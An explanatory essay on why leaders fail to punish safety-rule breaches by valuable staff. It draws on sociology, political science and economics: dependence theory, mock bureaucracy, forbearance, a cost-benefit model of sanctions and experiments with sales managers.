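# Why organisations fail to enforce safety policies against powerful staff

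## What selective non-enforcement is and how to recognise it

Selective non-enforcement occurs when a leader leaves one employee's breach of a safety policy unpunished but would punish a less valued employee for the same breach. Safety policies are the written rules that organisations handling something dangerous set for themselves to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires them. Examples include a laboratory's rule on solvents and an AI company's frontier safety framework, the published policy on how it tests and safeguards its most capable models. On paper, these rules usually apply to everyone. Sociologists of industry, political scientists and accident researchers have described practices close to selective non-enforcement, under names that differ somewhat in meaning.

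In an imaginary chemistry department, the safety policy forbids anyone to run a reaction alone at night. Two people break the rule in the same week, and the night porter writes down both names. One is a technician on a one-year contract. The other is a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a research laboratory and usually brings in its funding. Her grants pay the salaries of twenty people. The head of department sends the technician a written warning and cancels his after-hours key card. He speaks to the principal investigator informally at most, and puts nothing in her file, because her grant comes up for renewal in the spring and another university has shown interest in hiring her.

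Nothing so far shows that the head favoured her. She may have had written permission. Perhaps nobody in the department has followed the rule for years, in which case the technician's warning is the unusual event. Or the porter's note about her may never have reached the head.

### Where enforcement can stop

Enforcement means detecting a breach of a rule, establishing who is responsible and imposing a consequence or a correction. In *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021) write about states, but their advice to treat enforcement as a chain of actions also applies to employers. They argue that what looks like inaction from outside consists of people delaying, altering or blocking steps in that chain. That claim is a little too strong for an office, where a leader can simply never get round to something, but investigators can still look for such actions.

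To detect a violation, an organisation needs a person or device that can observe it. A powerful employee often controls who or what can observe her. She works in her own laboratory among her own staff, and may be able to keep inspectors out or switch off the logging.

Reporting depends on a witness who is willing to speak. A porter risks little by writing down a professor's name, but a doctoral student who needs that professor's signature on a thesis could lose a career. The student may therefore stay silent even if the professor makes no threat.

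Investigators need records and, in technical work, expertise, and the person under investigation may hold most of both. If she is the only one who understands the equipment, her account of the risk is hard to contradict.

The decision is the step most directly affected by the leader's own need for the staff member, and a thick file doesn't guarantee that anyone based the decision on it. *Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) describes how Italy's judicial council chose court presidents and chief prosecutors. The formal procedure drew on eight or nine reports and about thirty indicators for each candidate. But six commission members had to review 1,050 applications in four years, and factions within the magistrates' association settled the names beforehand. Nobody there was shielding a valued rule-breaker, but a disciplinary panel could work in the same way.

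A leader can reduce the sanction to a token or delay it until after the grant renewal. A threat to resign is also most useful at this stage, because the leader is now weighing a definite penalty against a definite loss. Leaders can also change the rule. Bozçağa and Holland (2018), in *Enforcement Process Tracing*, use "dilution" only for cases where politicians undercut a regulation's intent, as distinct from choosing not to enforce it. For example, a department dilutes its night-work rule if it rewrites the rule to exempt professors a week after a professor broke it.

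Follow-up means checking that the correction happened and lasted. It can fail when an administrator quietly restores a suspended key card, or when a leader treats a third breach as a first.

The process leaves less evidence the earlier it stops in this sequence. Waiving a penalty usually leaves some trace. If a student says nothing, there is no trace, and the leader can truthfully deny having known.

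### Power as dependence

Powerful staff are employees who are hard to replace and whose departure or ill will would seriously harm the leader, whatever their formal rank. Following the sociologist Richard Emerson, their power comes from the leader's dependence on them, which is greater when the leader needs what they provide and can't easily get it elsewhere. An engineer who alone understands the cooling plant therefore has much more of this power than a vice-president several grades higher whose work three colleagues could easily take over. An employee's outside option, the best position he or she could take on leaving, also matters, because a threat to leave is easy to believe when the employee would lose nothing by going.

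Power in this sense is a relationship between two particular people. The principal investigator may have power over her head of department but not over the university's president, who has forty investigators like her. Power also changes over time, and she may lose hers when her grants run out. So evidence that someone was senior or famous is not enough to show that the leader depended on them.

### Four things that look similar

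In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, his study of an industrial plant, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner introduced the term "mock bureaucracy" for rules that managers do not enforce and workers do not obey. He contrasted it with a "representative" pattern, where managers enforce the rules and workers follow them, and a "punishment-centred" pattern, where managers try to enforce the rules and workers resist.

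Sometimes a rule goes unenforced because nobody can follow it. British Rail once forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, to stand between two wagons while either was moving. Many of the couplings were too short to reach when the buffers were fully extended, so the best way to connect them was to stand in the gap while the wagons came together. Catino takes the case from a 1994 study of railway accidents and argues that punishment alone does little where the rule and the job conflict. A supervisor who let a shunter off was not giving him special treatment.

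What happens to the least valued person who breaks a rule distinguishes mock bureaucracy from selective non-enforcement. If that person also goes unpunished, the rule is not being enforced against anyone, which is mock bureaucracy. But the rule is still in the handbook, so management can cite it after an accident or use it to punish a technician. Once a leader punishes only replaceable staff for breaking it, general neglect of the rule no longer explains why others go unpunished.

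Sometimes a standard has slipped for everyone. Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to describe how a group comes to treat repeated departures from a standard as acceptable. After earlier launches, engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. According to the University of Chicago Press's summary of her finding, the people responsible redefined the damage as an acceptable risk each time, until this became routine. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports her point that conduct outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders.

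Under mock bureaucracy, people know they are ignoring a rule, but where deviance has become normal, they no longer think they are breaking one. It is then hard to accuse a leader of tolerating something that neither the leader nor anyone nearby thought was wrong.

Real cases mix the two. On the night of 30 August 2023, a train killed five maintenance workers on the track at Brandizzo, near Turin. According to the initial investigations, the man in charge of operations had let them start although the traffic controller had refused clearance in three phone calls over 21 minutes. In the following days, prosecutors and unions received hundreds of reports from workers who said their employers had sent them onto the track without authorisation. "The rule arrives, you sign it, and put it in the drawer," one interviewee told Catino, who applies both Gouldner's term and Vaughan's to the case. Both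 seem to fit, since a crew can hold a rule in contempt and also have stopped seeing the danger it guards against. Catino reconstructed the practice from documents, interviews and press reports, so the evidence of how far supervisors tolerated it comes largely from people speaking after the deaths. None of that evidence suggests that one valued employee was allowed to break rules that others had to follow.

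An **authorised exception** is a departure from a rule that someone entitled to approve it has approved in advance, with reasons. If the principal investigator had signed permission for that night, the head who took no action against her was applying the policy. If the head signs a waiver the next morning, that is still non-enforcement, because the approval came after the breach. Exceptions are harder to judge when only the most valued people get them. Even if each one is properly signed and reasoned, it is worth asking whether a technician with the same reasons would have got one.

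**A failure to detect.** A head who never heard about the night's work cannot have decided to overlook it. Most breaches of most rules probably go undetected, so nobody decides whether to enforce the rule. But ignorance can be deliberate. If the head has told the porter to stop sending notes about professors, he knows enough for his inaction to count as a decision.

### Unwilling or unable

The most careful work on distinguishing officials who choose not to enforce a law from those who cannot concerns street vendors and squatters. In *Voting for Forbearance*, the political scientist Alisha Holland (2015) defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". Under her definition, if the state lacks the staff or money to enforce the law, the result is only weak enforcement. If it has the capacity and its officials want the law applied, the result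 is effective enforcement. If officials have the capacity but prefer not to use it, the result is forbearance as long as they can reverse that decision. If they cannot reverse it because the state has given up its right to punish, the result is legalisation or something like an amnesty.

Bogotá shows how one might distinguish selective non-enforcement from a lack of money. From 2003 the city's mayors drew their strongest support from poor voters, and police operations against unlicensed vendors, most of them poor, fell steeply. In *Why all the illegal street vending?*, Holland points out that the police budget rose over the same years, which weakens the usual explanation that the city lacked money. The budget figures are not conclusive, since a police force can spend new money on other things. Holland also quotes a former mayor, Luis Garzón, who said that he was "not going to tell the police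 to repress", and this is probably stronger evidence. In Lima, poorer districts carried out fewer operations even though they often had more vendors. Holland found the same pattern in Santiago, where a single well-trained police force covers the whole city.

Two points about governments also apply to employers. First, being unwilling to enforce a rule because of the consequences is different from being unable to enforce it. A mayor who would lose votes by clearing the streets can still clear them, and a head of department who would lose a grant by suspending a professor can still suspend her. He is unwilling, perhaps for good reasons. He would be unable if her contract left discipline to a committee he could not convene. Second, Holland warns in a footnote that governments can withdraw resources as a way of not enforcing. A safety office with one part-time inspector may look weak, but somebody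 may have chosen to keep it that way in the budget round.

Holland's (2016) findings in *Forbearance* about why politicians hold back carry over much less well. She explains leniency by votes as well as private gain, and most of her cases concern leniency towards the poor. She mostly sets aside leniency towards people who are already strong as unsurprising. Dewey and colleagues argue that revocable leniency strengthens the enforcer, who can end it at any time. That probably holds for a street vendor in Bogotá, but the balance of power may run the other way between the head of department and the professor. He can formally end his leniency too, but she can respond by leaving, so she largely controls the consequences.

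Selective non-enforcement does not require a bad motive. Dewey and colleagues distinguish enforcement choices made for private benefit from those meant to help the organisation or the public. A head who holds back to protect twenty salaries may sincerely believe his choice is of the second kind.

### The test

A case counts fully as selective non-enforcement only if the leader knew of the breach, could have acted but did not, and treated, or would have treated, a less valued person more harshly. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each condition.

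| Condition | What can show it | Where such evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The leader knew | Emails, minutes, signed reports, testimony to an inquiry | An empty file may mean that nobody dared to write |
| The leader could have acted | The policy's text, contracts, sanctions the leader has used before | A board or a founder may be able to overrule the leader |
| The leader did not act | Personnel records, the employee's continued access or promotion | A private reprimand may leave no record |
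| A less valued person fared or would have fared worse | Similar breaches by different people, records covering many employees, the leader's own words | Breaches are seldom alike, and records omit what nobody reported |

The last condition is the hardest to check because it usually requires a comparison with something that did not happen. In the chemistry example, the technician and the professor broke the same rule in the same week, but real cases almost never match so closely. More often, only the powerful person has broken the rule. Even when two people have broken it, the leader can point to differences, such as that it was the professor's first offence, or that she has thirty years' experience of the reaction and the technician has one. Some of these differences are good reasons for treating people differently, which also makes them believable excuses.

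Dewey and colleagues recommend looking for unexplained gaps between comparable cases, or for changes over time while the rule stays the same. Bozçağa and Holland follow decisions step by step through the bureaucracy and compare the results with a statistical estimate of enforcement without interference. An organisation with good records could try something similar, but the records can mislead because the people who enforce the rules often compile the data. Suppose that technicians and professors as groups each commit ten breaches. Colleagues report eight of the technicians' breaches and two of the professors', and the head punishes six of the technicians' and both of the professors'. He looks stricter with professors on file because he punished all of their reported breaches and only three-quarters of the technicians'. Yet he punished six of the ten breaches technicians committed and only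 two of the ten professors committed.

An experiment avoids this problem by keeping the breach identical and changing only how valuable the offender is. It can show that the offender's value affects people's judgement, but not what a particular leader did. Inquiries with access to documents are best at establishing what a leader knew and did, but they seldom have reason to examine how a junior employee would have been treated. Ethnographers, who spend months inside a workplace, may hear a manager say outright that he would have sacked anyone else. When a case meets every condition except the last, the tolerance is documented, but we can only infer that it was selective.

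## Theories of why a dependent leader does not punish

The head of the chemistry department has the formal authority to suspend his principal investigator, but he doesn't use it. In the early 1960s sociologists began to explain relationships like this one by how much each person needs the other. Economists later modelled threats, bribes and disloyal deputies. Few of these writers had safety policies in mind, so their ideas need some adapting to explain why a leader doesn't punish a valued rule-breaker.

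### Power that does not come from rank

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) formalised the idea that power rests on dependence. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that this power equals B's dependence on A. His measure of dependence includes what B would have to give up to use an alternative, so an alternative reduces B's dependence less if it requires B to give up more.

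Two equations therefore describe any relationship, one for each side:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The principal investigator needs laboratory space and the university's name, which gives the head some power over her, but he also needs her grant. If several other universities would offer her the same, and nobody else can bring him that grant, she has more power over him than he has over her. Emerson treated power as a potential that shows only when one side makes a demand and the other resists. A head who has never tried to discipline her may not know which of them would give way.

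Emerson thought that lopsided relationships tend to move towards balance, and his equations allow four ways for this to happen. In the chemistry department they would look like this:

- The head wants the grant less, for instance because he plans for a smaller department.
- He finds the money elsewhere, perhaps by recruiting a second group in the same field.
- He makes her want more of what the department offers, usually by giving her status.
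- He leaves her fewer alternatives, for instance by agreeing with other universities that none will hire a scientist who is under investigation. Emerson linked this route to coalitions among the weak, such as organised labour.

Giving status is the easiest of these, since the giver loses little by granting prestige. Emerson imagined a group of five whose dependence on its most valued member is 5, while her dependence on the group is only 1. She would be the first to leave, so the group honours her until her dependence also rises to 5, which gives it some power over her. Emerson mentioned two experiments in which highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too. He took this as a sign that groups use special rewards to keep such people, and gain power over them as a result.

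Emerson's argument complicates the simple idea that dependence leads to leniency. If he is right, the people with the best outside options may follow the rules most closely, because the organisation has already rewarded them in exchange for good behaviour. He described the experiments in only a few lines, without group sizes or figures, so they are weak evidence. But they do suggest asking whether a leader who gave a star titles and money got any obedience in return.

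Emerson also described what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in is less painful. A head who doesn't dare enforce the night-work rule against the professor may come to sincerely believe that the rule is fussy. The balance of power stays the same, so the professor can still ask for more next time. Cost reduction may be one route from a single reluctant concession to the normalisation of deviance, though Emerson didn't discuss safety.

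Emerson's account of authority also matters for safety policies. He wrote that a dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but that they would side with the professor if the dean tried to make him polish the dean's car. Similarly, a department head who enforces a safety rule has the other chemists' support if they think the rule is sensible, and their combined support may outweigh even the power a chemist gets from a large grant. If they think the rule is silly, the head has to confront that chemist without their support.

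### Controlling what nobody else can predict

Emerson's theory applies to any relationship, from playmates to nations. Other sociologists studied how particular jobs create dependence. In 1962 David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have power beyond their official position. He argued that they control access to people, information and equipment, and that some are hard to replace. He drew on sociologist Thomas Scheff's study of a state mental hospital, where ward doctors stayed only a short time and had more paperwork than they could manage. Attendants took on some of the paperwork in exchange for a say in how the ward treated patients. When a doctor broke this agreement, they withheld information and cooperation.

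Mechanic also listed effort, interest and willingness to use power. A manager has little reason to withhold a reprimand from an engineer who could shut down the plant but would never do it.

*The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of French sociologist Michel Crozier's 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, draws on his research in France's state tobacco monopoly. Rules there fixed almost everything, including each person's tasks, and seniority decided who got which job, so supervisors had little with which to reward or threaten subordinates. Machine breakdowns were the one serious event that nobody could schedule, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. Production stopped until they came, so both production workers and supervisors depended on people whose work they could not judge.

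The maintenance workers also took steps to stay indispensable. *Power within organizations* (2012), an essay on the history of the subject, quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow as saying that they removed information from the files that would have made their work more predictable, and kept what they knew from machine operators and other engineers. The lower supervisors mostly gave up. Crozier found that they were barely involved in the factory's affairs, had few firm opinions and took no pride in any part of their work.

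Crozier concluded that "the more narrowly the organization is regulated, the greater the independence of the experts." Experts keep their freedom as long as nobody can reduce their task to a procedure, and that freedom gives them more power when nobody else has any. He also described a vicious circle in which a bureaucracy responds to failures by writing more rules and moving decisions further up, away from anyone who understands the problem. Suppose an organisation has an accident because an expert ignored a rule, and managers respond with twenty pages of new procedure. The procedure will bind the people who were already following the old one, and may leave the expert with more relative power.

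Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned Crozier's insight into a general theory about departments. They argued that a department gains power from a combination of three conditions: it copes with uncertainty for other departments, their work depends on what it does (centrality), and nobody else could easily take its place (low substitutability). A maintenance crew that leaves the machines broken creates uncertainty without coping with it, so nobody has a reason to depend on the crew.

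Hickson and his colleagues tested the strategic contingencies theory of power in small breweries, and then in packaging factories, because each had the same easily understood departments. Hickson recalled in 1989, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, that 22 months of work produced clear results, though he was assessing his own project. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory.

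Perrow's own survey of 2,633 people at twelve manufacturing companies gives a more direct reason for caution. He asked which department had the most power, and sales came first in ten companies. Research and development was almost always last, even though Perrow had expected it to do better in firms whose work was unpredictable. His explanation was that a department that already has power can steer the firm towards the kinds of uncertainty it knows how to handle. So doing difficult technical work in an uncertain field doesn't make someone powerful. However, both Perrow and Hickson's group studied departments, and a single scientist may have leverage over her manager even if her department has little over the firm.

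### Leniency that a good record earns

None of these theories requires the leader to like the person he spares. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed an explanation based on esteem. A group member builds up what Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit by showing competence and conforming to the group's expectations. The group then lets her deviate in ways it would not tolerate from a newcomer. Deviating uses up the credit, which eventually runs out if she doesn't earn more.

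Hollander tested part of this in 1960. He placed a confederate who was unusually good at the task in small groups of engineering students and had him break the groups' own procedures at different stages. The confederate had more influence when he conformed first and broke the procedures later. The experiment measured influence in a short exercise, and nobody in it had to decide whether to punish a dangerous act.

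In Hollander's theory, a professor who keeps breaking the night-work rule can run out of credit. Emerson's theory implies no such limit. If the whole department depends on a professor who depends on nobody, the head would find the fiftieth violation as hard to punish as the first. Credit can also protect someone with no outside option, such as a technician two years from retirement whose colleagues trust him completely.

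### When punishment costs more than it gains

Knowing that a leader depends on someone doesn't tell us whether the dependence is large enough to stop a punishment. A simple comparison of costs helps. The model here is an original illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature. A leader who considers only the organisation's interests enforces a rule when

s·Δp·H + D > q·R + c

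The terms on the left are the gains from enforcing, and those on the right are the costs:

- Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident if the leader enforces the rule against this person.
- H is the total harm the accident would do to everyone, inside and outside the organisation.
- s is the share of that harm which the organisation itself would bear.
- D is the value to the organisation of deterring other people from the same breach.
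- q is the chance that the sanction makes the person leave.
- R is the organisation's loss if that happens.
- c is the cost of the investigation and hearing.

If an accident would do $20bn of harm and a sanction lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the sanction prevents an expected $20m of harm. But if the company has only $1bn in assets, it can't lose more than that, so s is 5% and the company's expected gain is $1m. In this example, D and c are close to zero.

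An ordinary employee has a 10% chance of leaving if punished, and replacing him would cost $0.3m. The expected cost of punishing him is $0.03m, far below the $1m that punishment is worth to the company, so the company punishes him. A star who breaks the same rule and creates the same danger has a 20% chance of leaving, and her departure would cost $50m. The expected cost of punishing her is $10m, so the company does not punish her.

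Society would gain from punishing both. Punishment would avoid $20m of expected harm in each case, which is more than the $10m the company would lose by punishing the star. Society would lose less than that, because if she left she would presumably go on doing useful work for somebody else. But if she would be just as dangerous at her next employer, the sanction prevents harm only in the 80% of cases where she stays. The expected harm avoided then falls to $16m, which is still more than the $10m loss.

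An ordinary employee's threat to resign doesn't deter the company from punishing him, because even if he were certain to leave, the company would lose $0.3m and gain $1m. For the star, a 2% chance of leaving is enough to cancel the gain. A slight worry that the star might leave is therefore enough to deter a leader who depends on them this much, even if they never threaten to go.

Small changes to the star's case can reverse the decision:

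| Change to the star's case | Company's gain from enforcing | Its expected cost | Does it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | $10m | No |
| Milder sanction with a 1% chance of leaving and the same safety gain | $1m | $0.5m | Yes |
| The same mild sanction with only 40% of the safety gain | $0.4m | $0.5m | No |
| Ten colleagues would copy her if she went unpunished | $11m | $10m | Yes |
| A trained deputy reduces the loss from her departure to $4m | $1m | $0.8m | Yes |
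| The company bears 60% of the harm | $12m | $10m | Yes |

The milder sanction works because the measures that improve safety are often different from those that make staff resign. Requiring a second person in the laboratory at night lowers the risk of an accident. A public reprimand may do little more for safety, but it is much more likely to send the professor to a rival university. A leader who sees only dismissal and silence as options may therefore miss a correction that the star would accept. In this example, however, a sanction with a 1% chance of losing her is worth imposing only if it achieves at least half of the full safety gain.

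In the row about colleagues, each of the ten is assumed to add as much danger as she did, so each copied breach costs the company an expected $1m. Visible leniency can therefore become expensive quickly. The leader can avoid that expense by punishing her or by making sure that nobody finds out about the breach. Where secrecy is easy, the need to deter colleagues gives the leader a reason to hide the breach.

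If the cost of an investigation, c, exceeded $0.97m, the company would stop punishing the ordinary employee as well, and the rule would not be enforced against anyone, as in Gouldner's mock bureaucracy. This cost is higher for a star who holds the records and expertise that investigators need.

This reasoning assumes that leaders calculate. Real leaders can't perceive a one-in-a-thousand change in the probability of an accident, but they do notice an empty laboratory. They are also certain to bear the loss from a resignation, and soon, whereas an accident may happen after they retire. Their decisions are therefore probably more lenient than the formula implies.

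### A threat not worth carrying out

The company in the example could avoid the problem if the star believed it would punish her. Suppose the leader announces in September that anyone who breaks the rule will lose access to the laboratory. If the star believes him, she complies, because she values her laboratory more than a little convenience. The company gets safety and loses nothing, since it never has to punish anyone.

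In November the star breaks the rule anyway, and the leader has to decide whether to carry out his threat. He compares $1m with $10m and backs down. The star could have predicted this in September, so she had no reason to believe the announcement.

Economists call this a commitment problem. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it says it won't pay for a dam to protect them. Once the houses are there, it will build the dam, so people who expect this build the houses. Better intentions wouldn't help, because the government's decision is reasonable at each moment. The outcome is still worse than if it had been able to bind itself.

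A leader's concern for his reputation can partly solve this problem. If he will deal with many stars over the years, he may accept a $10m loss now so that the next one believes he will punish violations. This gain is the deterrence term D. It depends on other stars hearing about the punishment and thinking they would have received the same, and on the leader expecting to stay long enough to benefit. Punishing one person works poorly as a deterrent in an organisation with two or three irreplaceable people, each on special terms, because each can reasonably assume that her own case is different.

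The star also has a commitment problem. She can easily threaten to resign, but she would be foolish to leave if her best alternative is worse than staying and accepting the sanction. A leader who knows this should enforce the policy. The threat is credible if she already has an offer she prefers to staying on those terms, as an AI researcher might have from a rival company.

Al-Najjar and Forman model an employer who pays subordinates rents, meaning more than they need to stay. Each subordinate has something to lose, so each would rather the others challenged the employer, and nobody does. This seems to apply only to staff who must act together to succeed. Someone the organisation can't replace can challenge the employer alone, which may be why a head of department who is firm with fifty technicians can't control one professor.

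### Leaders who answer to someone else

The theories so far assume that the leader wants what is best for the organisation. But most leaders have interests of their own, and most also answer to a board, a dean or a group of owners. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this problem with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's results depend partly on effort and partly on conditions that the owner can't observe. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of these conditions, which he can hide but can't forge.

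When conditions are good, the worker wants the supervisor to hide the evidence, because the owner will then accept good results without asking for much effort. The worker can share what he gains with the supervisor. An owner who foresees this can reward the supervisor for evidence by at least as much as the worker would pay to suppress it, or change the worker's contract so that he gains less from concealment. She loses money or output either way, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to her than an honest one.

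A safety breach fits the model fairly well. The head of department can hide the porter's note much more easily than he can invent one. In return, he might get his name on a paper, a share of the credit for her discoveries, or a quiet life instead of money. Tirole assumed that the supervisor and worker could rely on each other to keep such a bargain, but real people can do so only through trust or mutual threat.

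A leader can stay silent about a breach because he depends on the star employee or because he is colluding with them, and the two call for different remedies. Under dependence, the company as a whole prefers to spare the star, and a board that knew about the breach would agree with the leader. In Tirole's model of collusion, the owners would want the rule enforced, but the leader hides the breach from them. What he tells the board is therefore better evidence of which explanation applies than what he tells the staff, because he would have reasons to hide the breach from staff in either case. Rewarding a leader for reporting breaches makes sense against collusion, but it achieves little if the board itself would rather keep the star.

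A leader can also choose whom to depend on. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A ruler needs a capable deputy, but a capable deputy is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, and so when to betray him. A ruler who feels weak may therefore prefer someone mediocre and loyal. Egorov and Sonin add that a dictator can't credibly promise a failed plotter any punishment short of death, which they see as one reason democracies attract more talented people into government. A leader who depends on a star has the opposite problem, because he has trouble making a threat of severe punishment credible.

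The model describes dictators and coups, which differ from employers and resignations, but it points to a kind of favouritism that the theories of dependence miss. An insecure leader may surround himself with people who could easily be replaced, and then protect them because they are loyal. A favoured employee who escapes punishment therefore need not be a star, since the leader may value her support in boardroom arguments far more than her work in the laboratory.

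### The case for leniency

The rule itself is often wrong, although the argument so far has assumed it is right. Shunters couldn't follow the British Rail rule about standing between wagons and still do their job. Rules also have to be written for the usual case, by people who may never have done the work. Crozier described bureaucracies in which the people who decide have no first-hand knowledge of the problem, and the people with that knowledge have no power to adjust or experiment. An expert who departs from the procedure may be the only person correcting an error in it.

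The cost comparison can include the leader's doubt about whether the star's way of working is dangerous at all. If it is dangerous, the sanction prevents $20m of expected harm, as before; otherwise, the organisation risks losing her for no reason. Counting her departure as a $10m loss, society gains from the sanction only if the chance that her way of working is dangerous exceeds one half. If the leader has good reason to think it is 80% likely to be safe, the sanction prevents only $4m of expected harm, which is less than the $10m loss, so leaving her alone is better for everyone.

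A leader may also overlook violations because he needs goodwill that he can't command. No rulebook covers everything, and Crozier pointed to French civil servants who went on strike by following every regulation to the letter, which brought their offices to a standstill. Crozier credited Gouldner with showing that a rule is useful to supervisors partly because they can choose not to apply it, which gives them something to bargain with. A head who overlooks a late form may get help at the weekend when a freezer fails. If he punishes every small lapse, people may also stop reporting lapses to him, and he would lose the information he most needs to prevent an accident.

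Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, go further and defend office politics in general. They argue that informal power helps keep an organisation aligned with its real situation, while formal authority and regulations tend to shield it from that situation. On this view, the professor has influence because the department would be in trouble without her grants, and a disciplinary code that ignored this would not reflect the department's real situation.

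These are good reasons to give experts discretion, but weaker reasons to give it only to valuable experts, since an equally experienced technician has as strong a claim. A leader who never asks whether the technician was right is acting because of the grant, even if he says he is deferring to expertise.

The expert's knowledge also has to concern the danger itself. The professor may know more than anyone else about the reaction but nothing about how fire spreads through the ventilation. It matters too whether anyone else can check her judgement. In Crozier's factory the maintenance workers did know best, but partly because they had removed the documents from the files. A leader who has only the expert's word that a practice is safe can't sensibly estimate the chance that she is wrong, and if she refuses to let anyone else check, he has reason to raise his estimate.

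Goodwill inside the organisation also does little for people outside it. The head and the professor can make a bargain that suits them both while the neighbours bear 95% of the risk. Salancik and Pfeffer's argument has the same gap. They argue that internal power aligns an organisation with reality, but that reality is made up of those the organisation needs, and it may not need the neighbours.

If the rule is wrong, quietly ignoring a breach is a poor way to deal with it. The bad rule stays in force for everybody else, and there is no record that anyone could learn from. Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one that can't correct its behaviour by learning from its errors. The leader could instead change the rule for everyone or approve an exception in advance. Either option would let the expert carry on but require someone to write down why. The defence is therefore strongest when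 the leader would be willing to put the leniency in writing and extend it to the next person with the same reasons.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories agree that some people will escape punishment, and disagree about who they are and what would end it.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Sanctions get lighter as a person becomes harder to replace, whatever her rank, and heavier once a successor is ready | Equally replaceable people fare very differently according to title |
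| Idiosyncrasy credit | A long record of competence and conformity buys leniency, which shrinks with each breach | The fifth breach gets the same shrug as the first |
| Collusion | The leader gains personally and hides the breach from the board | The board knows everything and approves |
| Loyalty | The leader protects allies, including easily replaced ones | Critics with rare skills get the same protection |
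| Efficient discretion | Spared breaches cause no more accidents than compliance does, and exceptions spread to others with the same reasons | Only valued people get exceptions, and their breaches do harm |

The theory that leaders weigh what they would lose by punishing against what they would lose by being lenient also predicts that leniency will be more common where outsiders would bear most of the harm, and less common where many colleagues have seen the breach. It predicts that valued staff will get private corrections more often than public penalties, and that the gap between valued and ordinary staff will narrow when the decision-maker doesn't depend on the offender.

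Timing may be the most useful evidence, because it avoids comparing two different people. Suppose a professor breaks the same rule every year, and the university first objects in the month after her grant expires. Her skill, her friends, her record and the danger are all the same as the month before, so the objection would be hard to explain except by the loss of the grant money.

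## Experiments and surveys on how people judge valuable rule-breakers

Many of the experiments that vary a rule-breaker's value concern sales staff, whose value to a company is easy to state as a figure.

### Sales managers and their best sellers

In the usual design, sales managers read about a salesperson who has acted unethically and choose how to discipline him. Some read that he is a top seller, others that he is a poor one. Early experiments found that managers go easier on top sellers for identical conduct. Bellizzi and Hasty (2003), in *Supervising Unethical Sales Force Behavior*, then tried to remove the difference with a company policy against the conduct, a history of repeated offences, a training programme on judging offences by severity alone, and finally a policy that prescribed the punishment. Top sellers still got lighter discipline every time.

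A prescribed punishment limits a manager's discretion about as much as a written rule can, so its failure matters for anyone drafting a safety policy. The result for repeated offences is also some evidence against idiosyncrasy credit, which should run out as offences add up, though that may take more offences than the experiment described. Neither result proves that training or fixed penalties never work, because an experiment can miss a modest effect.

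Comparing good performers with poor ones is a bigger problem. A manager may already want to get rid of his worst seller and welcome the excuse, so the gap may reflect harshness towards poor performers more than leniency towards good ones. DeConinck and Thistlethwaite, in *Sales Managers Perceptions Of The Appropriate Response To Unethical Sales Force Behavior*, gave sales managers two scenarios and found harsher discipline for poor performers, which either explanation could account for. They also found harsher discipline when the consequences were not severe, which is the opposite of what one would expect and a reason not to rely heavily on their results.

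Sales misconduct also tends to bring in money for the company, so a manager may be lenient because he thinks the offender was trying to help.

### Stealing from the employer

Justice, Cohen and Hermanson (2018), in *Star Employee Occupational Fraud*, removed that motive by making the employer the victim. They recruited 119 people with management experience through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each played an operations manager at a printing company who discovers that Chris, a team leader, has bought jewellery on a company credit card. Participants read that Chris was either a star who had substantially raised the manager's own bonus for five years or an average employee who had not directly contributed to it. The purchase cost either $500 or $5,000.

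Whether Chris was a star made no significant difference to what participants said they themselves would do. They then rated what most managers they had worked with would do, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (dismissal). The mean was 69 for the star and 78 for the average employee. When asked how likely those managers would be to tolerate the violation, participants gave a mean of 31 for the star and 20 for the average employee. Both effects are small by the usual conventions (Cohen's f of 0.24 and 0.22).

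So the conclusion depends on which answers to believe. Justice and colleagues relied on the answers about other managers, because people often give the respectable answer about themselves. Participants claimed to be stricter than their peers only when Chris was a star, which supports that choice. Frey, Adams and colleagues (2022), in a review of how managers respond to wrongdoing, note that managers want to be seen as fair. Admitting that they would spare a star would make them look unfair. But people also like to think they are fairer than everyone else, and the answers about "most managers" may partly reflect a common belief about stars rather than anything the participants had seen.

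A background question gives slightly firmer evidence. About half of the participants said they had seen one category of employee punished less severely than others for the same violation, but the question did not cover whether the favoured employees were the valuable ones.

The $5,000 purchase drew harsher discipline than the $500 one (80 versus 68), but the star's advantage was not measurably smaller for the larger sum. With only about thirty people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference. But Justice and colleagues note that Bellizzi similarly reported in 2006 that top sellers got lighter discipline whether or not the consequences for the company were serious.

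The description of the star, Chris, also mixes his value to the company with his value to the manager's own pay. A manager who spares Chris to protect his own bonus is more like Tirole's colluding supervisor than like a leader whose organisation can't do without someone.

### The next person to break the rule

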